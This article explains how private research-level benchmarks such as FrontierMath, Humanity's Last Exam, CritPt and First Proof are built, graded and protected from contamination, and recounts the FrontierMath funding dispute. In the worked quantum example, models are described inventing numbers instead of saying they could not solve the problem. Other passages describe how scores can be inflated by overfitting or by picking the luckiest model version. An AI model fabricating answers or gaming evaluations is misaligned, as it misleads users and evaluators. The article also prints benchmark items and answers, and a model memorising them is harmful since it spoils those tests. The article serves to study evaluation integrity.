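# Private benchmarks of research-level reasoning: how they are built and how to interpret gains from low scores

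## What is a private research-level benchmark, and why are its questions kept secret?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Most of these are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The questions in a private research-level benchmark come from working mathematicians and scientists, and a specialist typically needs hours or days to answer one. The answers are unpublished, and the organisers keep much of the material secret so that models cannot learn the answers in training.

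An *item* is a question together with its reference answer, and the *answer key* is the set of all reference answers. A model's *accuracy* is the share of items it answers correctly, averaged across runs if the testers ran it more than once.

Researchers wanted harder tests because the older ones had become too easy for the best models. One common test, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), had thousands of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects. By January 2025 the best models answered more than 90% of them correctly, and Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave this as their reason for assembling a harder test in *Humanity's Last Exam*. This condition is called *saturation*, in which the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. If one model scores 91% and another 93%, the second may be far more capable, but the test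 has too few hard questions to show the difference.

Mathematics had reached the same point slightly earlier. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched its benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) noted in *FrontierMath* that top models scored above 90% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. None of the six models they tried solved more than 2% of the new problems. But in September 2026, OpenAI reported in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath.

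### How an automatically scored question works

Epoch AI explains in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that the model receives a problem and instructions on how to work and how to submit an answer. It can reason at length and run Python code. It then submits a short Python function, and a script runs the function and compares the result with the answer key. A correct result earns 1 point, and anything else, including no submission, earns 0.

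Only the final answer is scored, not the reasoning. This makes scoring easy and consistent, but a lucky guess or a right answer from a faulty argument gets full credit. Question writers therefore look for questions whose answers are hard to guess. Besiroglu and colleagues asked for answers that were large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, with less than a 1% chance that someone could guess correctly without doing the work.

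*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a physics benchmark made up of "challenges", each a small research project divided into easier "checkpoints". One published checkpoint concerns four qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. A circuit links them into two entangled pairs, using one two-qubit gate per pair. Each gate fails with probability *p*, and a failure produces one of 15 equally likely errors. The answer gives how faithfully the circuit produces the intended state, as a function of *p*.

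Three of the 15 errors leave an entangled pair unchanged, so each gate damages the state with probability 12*p*/15. The state survives only if neither gate damages it, so the answer is (1 − 12*p*/15)². The grading script uses computer algebra to test whether two formulas are equivalent, so it would also accept the expanded form, 1 − 8*p*/5 + 16*p*²/25. The full challenge adds a fifth qubit that flags certain errors. Its answer would be hard to guess because it contains a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials in *p*, with coefficients such as 32768/253125.

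Other benchmarks score answers differently. About a quarter of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are multiple-choice, and the rest have short exact answers. A second language model compares each response with the answer key, allowing for differences of format such as a decimal in place of a fraction. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, asks for whole proofs. Two correct proofs of the same statement may have little in common, so a script can't grade them by matching them against a key. In the project's second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), at least two expert referees graded each solution without knowing which AI system had written it.

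In every case, the score depends on both the model and its *scaffold*, which is the set of prompts, tools, token budget and control program used during the test. (A token is a unit of text that language models process, either a short word or a piece of a longer one.) Epoch AI's scaffold for FrontierMath limits each problem to 1,000,000 tokens, and a model that reaches 660,000 must submit an answer in its next message. More elaborate scaffolds, which First Proof calls harnesses, split a problem into steps, check the work and call one or more models many times. The scaffold can have a large effect on the score. First Proof (2026) reported that in the October 2026 round, GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven of ten problems, while ProofCouncil, a harness that uses Astra and several other models, solved nine.

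### What makes a question research-level

A textbook exercise usually follows a chapter that teaches its method, and its solution is in print or soon will be. Competition problems demand more ingenuity, but they are designed for contestants to finish within hours and without specialist training. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) calls contest mathematics "an artificial domain" that does not reflect what researchers do.

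Their own questions came up in the course of their research. Most are lemmas, intermediate statements used to prove a larger theorem, that they had proved in about five pages or less and not yet published. The CritPt physicists altered published results so that the known answer no longer applied, applied established methods to systems where they need real adaptation, or asked for steps of a calculation that a paper had skipped. They compared the difficulty to that of a warm-up exercise that a principal investigator might give a junior graduate student. "Research-level" here therefore refers to fairly small questions that come up within research.

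Humanity's Last Exam fits the description less well. Some of its questions need graduate-level reasoning, but others test very specific knowledge, such as how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. An ornithologist with the right specialism might answer that at once. The benchmark still belongs with the others because experts wrote its questions so that the models of the time could not answer them and a quick internet search would not find the answers.

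Someone must already have solved the problem so that there is an answer to score against, but the solution must not have appeared anywhere a model could have found it. Unless an expert makes a question specially, it meets both requirements only after a researcher has found the result and before they publish it. These questions are worth protecting because they take so much work to produce. Abouzaid, Blumberg and their co-authors estimate that a typical mathematician might create and solve a few suitable ones in a year. CritPt's contributors spent an average of more than 40 hours of expert effort on each challenge.

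### How a published question ends up in a model's memory

The threat is *contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training text or in sources the model can look up during the test. It usually happens without any intent to cheat. Researchers publish a benchmark so that others can use and check it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how people then quickly copy new test questions to code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets. Developers of language models want nearly all the text they can get, so they collect those pages too. Training adjusts the model to predict that text, and when a tester later poses one of the questions, the model can complete the passage from its training text instead of solving the problem.

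*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the example of a GSM8K question that contains the sentence "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If someone types only "Jerica is" and a model completes the sentence word for word, the model was very probably trained on the question, because nothing else would make those words likely.

Developers can filter their training text for known test questions, but filters work best on exact copies. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists other ways questions can get into the text, including blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups, which preserve the structure of a problem in different words. Translations do the same. Developers can't be sure they have found every version of a question among trillions of tokens.

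*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores rise when test problems appear in the training data. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on clean text to which they had added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, with solutions. With ten copies or fewer, accuracy stayed near that of the uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies, it jumped to its ceiling. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to almost nothing, because the models had learned those particular texts and no usable mathematics.

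A single copy changed the models' predictions but had no visible effect on accuracy, so one stray copy does not guarantee a correct answer. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that almost all the models with one copy in their training text predicted the official solutions better than they could have after any amount of training on the clean text. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but further training on fresh text weakened the effect. The largest of these models had 344 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than a leading commercial model, so the thresholds do not carry over directly.

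The evidence for commercial models is indirect. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which other researchers wrote a private set of new questions in the style of GSM8K and found that accuracy was up to 13% lower on it for some popular model families. Such a gap indicates *overfitting*, meaning that a model does better on known test items than on equally hard unseen ones. Overfitting can result from contamination, or from a developer repeatedly adjusting a model or its prompts to raise the score on a familiar set of questions.

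Organisers treat a question as spoiled after a single publication because, once the answer is out, testers cannot reliably tell whether a model solved the question or had already seen the answer. A published answer cannot be withdrawn, and outsiders rarely get to see what text a company trained on. Many newer models can also search the web during the test, so they could find the answer even if it was not in their training data. Abouzaid, Blumberg and their co-authors accepted this when they made their first ten questions public, writing that the questions could not be used again.

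### Four ways of keeping a secret

A benchmark's *private set* is the items its organisers do not publish. Its *held-out set* is the items, or only their solutions, that the organisers withhold even from a developer who has access to the rest. The distinction matters for FrontierMath because OpenAI paid for it and can see most of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, written before the benchmark's June 2026 revision, reports that OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the three lower tiers. The other 53 solutions were held out.

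Outsiders cannot inspect secret questions and have to trust whoever runs the test, which Al-Lawati and colleagues count as an argument against relying on secrecy. Organisers can avoid this problem by publishing everything and writing new questions for the next round, but then each round is a different test, and a higher score may only mean that the questions were easier.

| Benchmark | Field | Number of items | What is public | What is withheld | Who runs the test |
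|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 338 (295 in Tiers 1–3, 43 in Tier 4) | 12 problems | The other 326, though OpenAI has access to a subset | Epoch AI |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Over a hundred academic subjects | 2,500, plus a private set | The 2,500 questions | The private set, kept to detect overfitting | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organise it; anyone can test a model on the public questions |
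| CritPt | Physics | 71 challenges, with 190 checkpoints | The challenge questions, and the solution to one | Answers to the other 70 challenges | Anyone, through the organisers' grading server; the company Artificial Analysis tests new models regularly |
| First Proof | Mathematics | 10 per round, three rounds in 2026 | Problems, solutions and referee reports, after the second and third rounds | Solutions until the end of a round; since the second round, the problems too until testing is over | First Proof since the second round; participants themselves in the first |

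Humanity's Last Exam is therefore a public benchmark with a private check, and First Proof is private only temporarily. "Private" describes all four benchmarks loosely, and the differences between them matter whenever someone quotes a score.

Suppose a company announces that its new model has gone from 2% to 10% on one of these tests. A reader first needs to know whether the score is sound, which depends on who had seen the questions, how many reference answers were wrong, what scaffold the testers used and how much luck was involved. If the score is sound, the reader still has to work out what a change of that size means for the model's ability to do research.

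## How are the questions written and selected?

Questions for these benchmarks are difficult to write because they must be hard enough to occupy a specialist, yet have an answer simple enough for software to mark. CritPt, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam follow much the same rules for questions but obtained them in very different ways. CritPt worked closely with a small group of physicists and put about a working week into each question. Humanity's Last Exam invited submissions from experts worldwide, rejected any question that AI models could answer, and gave each of the rest a few minutes of human review.

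### Three production lines

For CritPt, Zhu and colleagues recruited more than 50 physicists at 30 institutions, from senior doctoral students to professors, and worked with them for seven months. A coordinator first spent at least an hour explaining to each contributor how language models work and what the benchmark needed. The contributor then wrote a question from their own research and a solution, often more detailed than a journal article, with derivations, code, supporting data and references. Some questions came from parts of research that are rarely published, such as failed attempts and tedious intermediate calculations.

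The contributor and the coordinators then revised the draft together, usually over three or more rounds and up to ten for the most complicated questions. They also read language models' responses to the drafts, looking for ambiguous wording, formatting problems and loopholes that let a model reach the answer without doing the physics. Researchers in closely related areas reviewed the result, other physicists checked the algebra, and a science writer edited the text. The 71 finished challenges took more than 2,800 hours of expert work in all. About a third concern condensed matter (the physics of solids and liquids), and almost half span more than one branch of physics.

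FrontierMath's problems came from more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, Fields medallists and International Mathematical Olympiad question writers. Every problem had to be new and unpublished. Other mathematicians checked that the answer was correct, the statement was unambiguous and the difficulty rating was fair. Besiroglu and colleagues also had reviewers look for shortcuts that would let a model answer without doing the mathematics. A second review of a random sample found errors in about one in 20 problems. The revision of June 2026 found many more.

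Epoch AI sorts the problems into four tiers of difficulty, the last of which it added later. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take several days.

To collect thousands of questions for Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues offered a $500,000 prize pool. They paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries contributed. Each had to supply a question, its answer, a full explanation, and their name and institution.

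The submission platform put every question to several leading language models before a person reviewed it. It logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed to answer about 13,000 questions correctly. (Contributors could presumably rework a question and try again, so the number of different questions was probably below 70,000.) Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored these 13,000 questions from 0 to 5 and suggested improvements, with one to three reviews per question. A diagram in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, shows about 6,000 candidates after this first round. In a second round, the organisers and the most thorough of the first reviewers picked the best of these for the 2,500 public questions and a private set. A second private set later came from thousands of late submissions.

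Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam had far less time per question than CritPt's reviewers. The organisers estimated that a review would take three to five minutes and did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five. Even a question with three reviews therefore got only about 15 minutes of checking in the first round. That is enough time to see whether a question is clear and suitably advanced, but often too little to tell whether its answer is right, and wrong answers got through.

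### What the design rules prevent

All three benchmarks require answers that nobody can simply look up. CritPt's contributors wrote new questions whose answers were not online, though publicly known physics was enough to solve them. After releasing their questions, Phan and colleagues looked for ones that a model answered correctly with a search tool but wrongly without it. People then reviewed those questions and removed any whose answers were easy to find.

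Zhu and colleagues have some evidence that their precautions worked, because searching the web helped GPT-5 only a little. GPT-5, the strongest model in their 2025 tests, solved 9.4% of the challenges when it could run code and 11.7% when it could also search the web. With 70 challenges and five runs of each, the difference is about eight correct answers in 350 attempts.

The rule is hard to apply strictly because research questions grow out of published work. *Theoretical physics benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents 57 physics problems, 11 of them at research level. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the solution to one of the 11 appears, without the steps, in a footnote of an earlier paper. A model may also know a closely related result that a human researcher has never come across. They call this "superhuman literature knowledge" and found it one of the main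 difficulties in building the set.

The questions must also be hard to answer by guessing. Physics makes guessing easier because values such as 0, 1/2 and π recur often. In condensed matter, materials with quite different microscopic structures can share the same whole number, which describes an overall property of their quantum states. A model that had seen many such results could give the usual value without analysing the material. CritPt's contributors therefore chose systems and quantities for which faulty reasoning would give a different result from correct reasoning. Most of their answers include something specific to the system, such as a decimal number to several places, a large integer or a long formula.

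When the interesting question has a yes-or-no answer, CritPt's contributors ask several related questions and give credit only if the model answers all of them correctly. The chance of guessing five yes-or-no answers correctly is about 3%. Seven questions would be needed to bring it below the 1% limit that Besiroglu and colleagues set for FrontierMath.

Humanity's Last Exam is weaker in this respect. Its multiple-choice questions, 24% of the total, have at least five options each. Someone who guessed at random on these and got everything else wrong would score up to 4.8% overall, on average. Phan and colleagues encouraged contributors to add options or make other changes when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

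A question also needs one definite answer, or a model can be marked wrong for a reasonable reading the author didn't intend. CritPt's contributors state every symbol, convention and physical unit. For Humanity's Last Exam, reviewers rejected questions about what is ethical, and asked contributors to explain unusual jargon and to date legal questions with a phrase such as "as of 2024". Some multiple-choice questions still ask for the most plausible option because their authors could not find a form with a strictly provable answer, and experts are more likely to disagree about these.

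### A worked example: detecting errors in a quantum computer

CritPt's one fully public challenge, "Quantum Error Detection", illustrates the rules. Qubits are easily disturbed, so physicists spread the information in a few qubits over a larger number. This challenge uses four physical qubits to carry the information of two, which lets measurements detect many disturbances. The scheme cannot correct the errors, so the experimenter discards any run in which a measurement detects one.

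A circuit prepares a simple starting state on these four qubits, using five two-qubit gates and a fifth qubit that serves as an alarm. As in the earlier example, each gate fails with probability *p*, in one of 15 ways. The model has to give a formula in *p* for how often the state is correct among the runs that raise no alarm of any kind.

The contributor specified many details that a specialist might have expected to choose, including how the qubits are numbered, the order in which to read the gates, how gates fail and which runs to discard. Without the list of 15 errors, two competent physicists could have assumed different kinds of noise and derived different formulas.

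The first checkpoint is the earlier example, which has only two gates, each linking one pair of qubits, and no error detection. The state is correct with probability (1 − 4*p*/5)².

The second checkpoint keeps those two gates and adds error detection. Its answer takes only a few more steps:

1. Each pair can suffer three distinguishable kinds of damage, and each kind has probability 4*p*/15.
2. The measurements miss the damage only if both pairs suffer the same kind. This happens with probability 3 × (4*p*/15)², or 16*p*²/75.
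3. The experimenter keeps a run if neither pair is damaged or if the measurements miss the damage. The probability of keeping it is therefore (1 − 4*p*/5)² + 16*p*²/75, which equals 1 − 8*p*/5 + 64*p*²/75.
4. The share of kept runs with a wrong state is the result of step 2 divided by that of step 3. The answer is 1 minus this share.

If each gate fails 1% of the time, the state is wrong in about 1.6% of runs without error detection, compared with about one in 46,000 kept runs with it. A researcher would want to know this about the scheme, so the checkpoint is a useful question by itself as well as a step towards the full challenge.

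Each of the five gates can either work or fail in one of 15 ways, so there are 16⁵ combinations, just over a million. An error at an early gate also spreads through the later ones. The physicist who wrote the challenge says solving it requires a program that follows each error through the circuit. The answer is the ratio of fifth-degree polynomials mentioned earlier, and a counting mistake would usually change its coefficients.

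| Question | Combinations of gate outcomes | Form of the answer | GPT-5 without tools | GPT-5 with a code tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1: two gates, no error detection | 256 | A squared expression | 5 of 5 runs correct | 5 of 5 |
| Checkpoint 2: two gates, with error detection | 256 | 1 minus a ratio of second-degree terms | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Full challenge: five gates and an alarm qubit | 1,048,576 | 1 minus a ratio of fifth-degree polynomials | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

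Asking for a formula also makes it harder to earn the point by guessing. At a gate failure rate of 1%, the correct answer to the full challenge is about 0.99993. If the question had asked for that number and allowed an error of 0.01%, a model could have answered "1" and received the point. The physicist read the models' responses and found that some did answer 1. Others invented the numbers they needed and produced a different formula on each attempt. None said that it could not solve the problem. All these guesses scored zero because the grader compared formulas.

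A model receives the checkpoints one at a time in a single conversation, and the last one here repeats the full question. Zhu and colleagues either have the model build on its own earlier answers, mistakes included, or give it the correct answer to each checkpoint before it tries the next. Across the benchmark, GPT-5 without tools solved 4.0% of the full challenges. It solved 14.4% of the checkpoints when it relied on its own earlier answers and 20.5% when it was given the correct ones. In the quantum example, the correct answers didn't help it with the final question, because it still had no reliable way to do the count.

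### How a program marks the answer

CritPt collects each answer in two steps. The model first works through the problem in ordinary language and mathematics and states a final answer. It is then given a short code template and asked to fill in that answer without further reasoning. The template for the quantum challenge defines *p* as a symbol and leaves one line blank for the formula. If a model had to write code from the start, it might convert a formula too early and spoil its working. A grader that had to find the answer in pages of free text would make more mistakes.

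The program then marks the answer in one of three ways:

- **Numbers.** It checks whether the number lies within a tolerance set by the physicist who wrote the question. If the answer is exact, the two numbers must agree to 12 significant digits.
- **Formulas.** The equivalence test described earlier uses SymPy, a free computer algebra package. Where the standard simplifications are not enough, the organisers add routines for that particular answer.
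- **Code.** Some formulas are too complicated for SymPy or have too many equivalent forms. The model then submits a small program, and the grader runs it on test cases selected by physicists.

If an answer has several parts, all of them must be right.

Chung and colleagues also mark by test cases, as in this undergraduate problem. A photon with energy *E* hits an electron at rest and bounces off at angle *θ*. The model has to write a function that returns the photon's new angular frequency. The correct formula is 1 / [*ħ*/*E* + *ħ*(1 − cos *θ*)/(*mc*²)], where *m* is the electron's mass, *c* the speed of light and *ħ* the reduced Planck constant. The grader runs the model's function and the expert's on the same inputs and compares the outputs, so it doesn't matter how the model arranged the formula.

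The choice of test inputs matters. Suppose a model omits the electron's recoil and answers *E*/*ħ*. At an angle of zero, this matches the correct answer, so a grader that tested only that case would accept the mistake. At 90 degrees, with *E* equal to *mc*², the correct frequency is half the model's. Chung and colleagues therefore spread their test cases over different ranges of the inputs.

A model answers a FrontierMath question by submitting a function that takes no inputs and returns one fixed object, often an integer or a SymPy expression. Epoch AI tells the model in advance what type of object to return and gives the function 30 seconds to run. The model can therefore submit 3⁵⁰⁰ as a calculation instead of typing out its 239 digits.

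For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues use a language model to compare each response with the reference answer. They instruct it to decide only whether the two match, not to solve the problem or argue for another answer. In their example, the model used a trigonometric identity to recognise that two different-looking expressions were equal. This works well enough for short answers, but Chung and colleagues found it very error-prone for theoretical physics, because language models often could not tell whether two expressions were equivalent. When they asked models to grade entire solutions, the grades differed considerably between models and from human graders' grades.

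### What the rules keep out

These benchmarks can include only research questions that end in a checkable answer. A program cannot mark a response to "Prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers" by comparing it with a key. It can mark a response to "What is the 10,000th prime number?" (104,729), but that question doesn't test the ability to write a proof. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam gave a score of 0 to questions that began "Give a proof of", "Explain why" or "Provide a theory that explains". First Proof uses human referees, so it can include some of the questions that the other benchmarks exclude.

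Even some calculations with a definite result are unsuitable. Chung and colleagues left out every problem whose final answer contained a tensor (an array of quantities that changes in a fixed way when the coordinates change), a derivative, an integral or a manifold (a space that may be curved). All of these are common in theoretical physics, but the same answer can take too many forms. For example, a circle of radius 1 is *x*² + *y*² = 1 in Cartesian coordinates and *r* = 1 in polar coordinates. A solution to Einstein's equations of gravity has infinitely many such descriptions, and a grader would have to recognise them all. These objects still appear in the working of some problems, and Chung and colleagues have kept some of the excluded problems until better graders exist.

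Requiring answers that a program can check probably limits mathematics more than physics. Chung and colleagues observe that theoretical physicists mostly calculate directly, whereas mathematicians more often try to prove broad, exact statements through indirect arguments. A long calculation already ends in a result that a program can check. To turn a theorem into a FrontierMath problem, a mathematician has to find a number or other object that a solver could get right only by understanding the theorem, and some theorems have no such object.

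CritPt questions on experimental physics can require a model to design or interpret an experiment, but not to run the equipment. In every field, whoever writes the question also does part of the research in advance by choosing the problem, deciding which assumptions are reasonable and making sure that a solution exists. Chung and colleagues think that two of the most important parts of theoretical work are showing why a question matters and arranging a series of research-level steps to answer it, but their benchmark tests only the individual steps.

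### Should organisers reject questions that models can solve?

*Adversarial filtering* means keeping only the questions that current models fail. Humanity's Last Exam required every question to pass such a filter. Its platform tested each text-only question on six models: GPT-4o, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. It tested questions with images on the four models that could process them. Every model had to fail an exact-answer question, while at most one could answer a multiple-choice question correctly.

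The allowance for multiple-choice questions makes sense because models can guess correctly. Suppose that none of the six models knows the answer to a question with five options, and that each guesses independently. The chance that all six guess wrong is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A rule that required every model to fail would reject nearly three-quarters of such questions, even though no model knew the answers. Allowing one model to answer correctly would keep about 66% of them.

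Filtering is an easy way to handle a large number of submissions. Without it, reviewers would have faced tens of thousands of questions, many of them too easy to include. But filtering also lowers the scores of the models used in the filter, and *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes the low scores as "partially by design". It also lets through questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that solves such a question correctly is marked wrong.

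Phan and colleagues warn that models may also fail questions that don't test advanced knowledge. A long multiplication, for example, would have been hard for the models used to filter questions because they could not use a calculator or run code. Second-round reviewers had instructions to put such questions in a category called "Easy questions models got wrong". They also had to check that the model's answer was wrong, since the automatic comparison sometimes rejected correct answers.

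When Phan and colleagues later tested the finished benchmark, models correctly answered some questions they had failed before, partly because the same model can give different answers on different occasions. The organisers kept these questions rather than apply the strictest form of filtering, which would have meant deleting them and repeating the process until scores were close to zero.

Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, say they avoided choosing CritPt questions based on how a particular model behaved, so that comparisons between models would be fair and the benchmark would stay useful for longer. This policy allows questions that some models solve reliably. GPT-5 and two older OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, each solved the first checkpoint of the quantum challenge in all five runs without tools, so filtering out questions that any one of them could solve would have removed it.

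This contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because CritPt's contributors had access to leading models and were encouraged to experiment with them and read their responses while revising the questions. Zhu and colleagues say that these observations deeply changed the benchmark's design. A physicist who has watched a model easily solve one draft may well make the next one harder, even if no rule requires it. But contributors had little opportunity to do this with GPT-5, which came out near the end of data collection. Selection against GPT-5 therefore explains little of its 4.0% score on the full challenges, although questions written with earlier models' weaknesses in mind may have been hard for it too.

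## Who can see the questions, and can leakage be detected?

Most leading models run only on their makers' servers. To test one on a secret question, the organisers have to send the question to the company that would gain most from knowing it. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, compare this with the SAT, the American college admissions test. A student remembers few of the questions, but a company can record every question it receives and may later train a model on them.

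### Degrees of privacy

The strictest arrangement gives the developer neither the questions nor the answers before the test. Until the revision of June 2026, Epoch AI treated 20 of the 48 private problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4 this way, while OpenAI had the other 28 and their solutions. A developer that has never received a question can't train on it or use it to choose between versions of a model. Outsiders still have to trust Epoch AI to keep the problems safe and score the answers fairly.

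This protection weakens the first time a model is tested on the problems. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro on all 48 problems through OpenAI's website, it sent the text of the 20 held-out problems to OpenAI's servers. It did not send the solutions, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI read the problems, but outsiders cannot check what a company does with its records.

Testers can avoid this exposure if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), because other companies can then run the model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes testing the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on the servers of another company, Fireworks, for data security. The model did equally well there on public benchmarks. But the connection to Fireworks failed so often that Epoch AI used only 100 randomly chosen problems from Tiers 1–3, which made the score less precise.

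When a model's weights are secret, testers often have to rely on the developer's promise not to look at the questions. Epoch AI's staff tested Google's AI co-mathematician, a system of AI agents for mathematical research, by entering the Tier 4 problems into its interface and collecting the answers themselves. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them during the test. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems.

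A developer may also have the questions but not the answers. Epoch AI held out the solutions to 53 problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, but OpenAI had the text of those problems. OpenAI could not train on the held-out solutions or score its models against them. But a company in this position could pay mathematicians to solve the problems, or train its models on similar ones, so withholding answers protects a benchmark less than withholding questions.

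Organisers can also publish encrypted answers and release the key later, as First Proof did in its first round. Nobody can read the answers during the test, and afterwards anyone can check that the organisers did not change them.

Unsolved problems have no known answers to keep secret. Epoch AI has built a public benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, from 68 problems that had no known solution as of August 2026. A model whose training text ends before then cannot have learned a solution from it. The models work offline with a collection of mathematics papers. As solutions appear, Epoch AI can leave out any problem solved before a model's training text ends and compare all the models on the rest, so the benchmark will shrink.

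Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions and answers secret but publishing the benchmark's design, including what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it measures this. They also want organisers to disclose who shaped the benchmark, because an organisation that sells services to AI companies might favour its clients. Critics raised a similar worry about FrontierMath.

### The FrontierMath dispute

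OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems that formed the core of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that Epoch AI had approached several potential funders and the technology investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. Under the agreement between OpenAI and Epoch AI, OpenAI owned the problems and had access to them and their solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results. But it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, so OpenAI's competitors did not have the same access.

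Epoch AI did not mention OpenAI when it announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Their agreement required OpenAI's permission, which Epoch AI had requested but received only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". Epoch AI did not yet explain what OpenAI owned or could see.

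An Epoch AI contractor then complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians had written problems without knowing of OpenAI's involvement. The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements, and according to the post, most believed that only Epoch AI would use the problems. In January, Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, had apologised and acknowledged that OpenAI had "a large fraction of FrontierMath problems and solutions".

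Besiroglu said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier. But Epoch AI later stated that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring their work. It had told some of them, without naming the company, and it admitted that it should have been more systematic.

To protect the scores, OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. A second safeguard, a held-out set of 50 problems that OpenAI would receive without the solutions, was still being finalised by Epoch AI. Besiroglu had referred to it as a set that OpenAI had not seen, which gave some readers the impression that it already existed. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the new set.

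Critics thought some mathematicians would have refused to contribute if they had known about OpenAI's involvement, especially any who wanted to help the public track dangerous abilities but not help a company develop them. Critics also pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it was keeping its verbal promise not to train on the test, and that a company can benefit from a test in other ways.

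For example, suppose a company has ten equally good versions of a model, each of which solves 20% of such problems on average. If the company tests them all on the same 28 problems, the highest-scoring version will typically solve about three more than average through luck alone. Publishing that version's score will overstate the model's ability, even though the company never trained it on the problems. A company that tests every new version during development can also steer its work towards whatever raises the score.

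An OpenAI employee said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. There is no public evidence that it did, but OpenAI ran the o3 test itself before a held-out set was finished, so no one could yet check the score against problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked. When Epoch AI later tested o3, it got a lower score, which differences in scaffold and problem set may explain. The complaint about disclosure is much better supported than the claim that OpenAI used the data, and Epoch AI accepted it.

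Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It also protected Tier 4, a later expansion, more strictly than the original problems by withholding the 20 held-out problems as well as their solutions. Epoch AI now states on FrontierMath's results page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and "has exclusive access to a subset" of it, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. The counts given here for OpenAI's access predate the June 2026 revision, which removed 12 problems.

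Epoch AI has also disclosed that xAI paid it to evaluate Grok 4 in July 2025 and provided computing credits. Epoch AI says that it signed no non-disclosure agreement and publishes its results whatever they are. Grok 4 scored only 2% on Tier 4, in a run where connection errors affected eight of the 48 problems.

### GSM1k: writing a fresh copy of an old test

Researchers test for leakage mainly by looking for overfitting, comparing a model's scores on questions it may have seen with its scores on equally hard new ones. The simplest method is to compare questions from before and after the model's training data ends. Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones. The difference is striking, but the samples were small and the recent problems may have been harder.

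Researchers at Scale AI took much more care over difficulty in the 2024 experiment that Al-Lawati and colleagues cite. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting benchmark, GSM1k, which has 1,205 new problems modelled on GSM8K. People wrote all of them without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took about the same number of steps to solve.

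A second person then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of the 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed this check. A general quality audit removed another 44. The researchers then dropped some of the rest so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, since language models tend to do worse with larger numbers.

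They checked the match in three ways:

- They showed people five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and paid them for spotting the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- They asked 14 people to solve as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. The average was 4.1 problems for GSM8K and 4.4 for GSM1k, so the new problems were probably no harder.
- They tested two language models that could not have learned GSM8K because their training text was older. Both did about equally well on the two sets.

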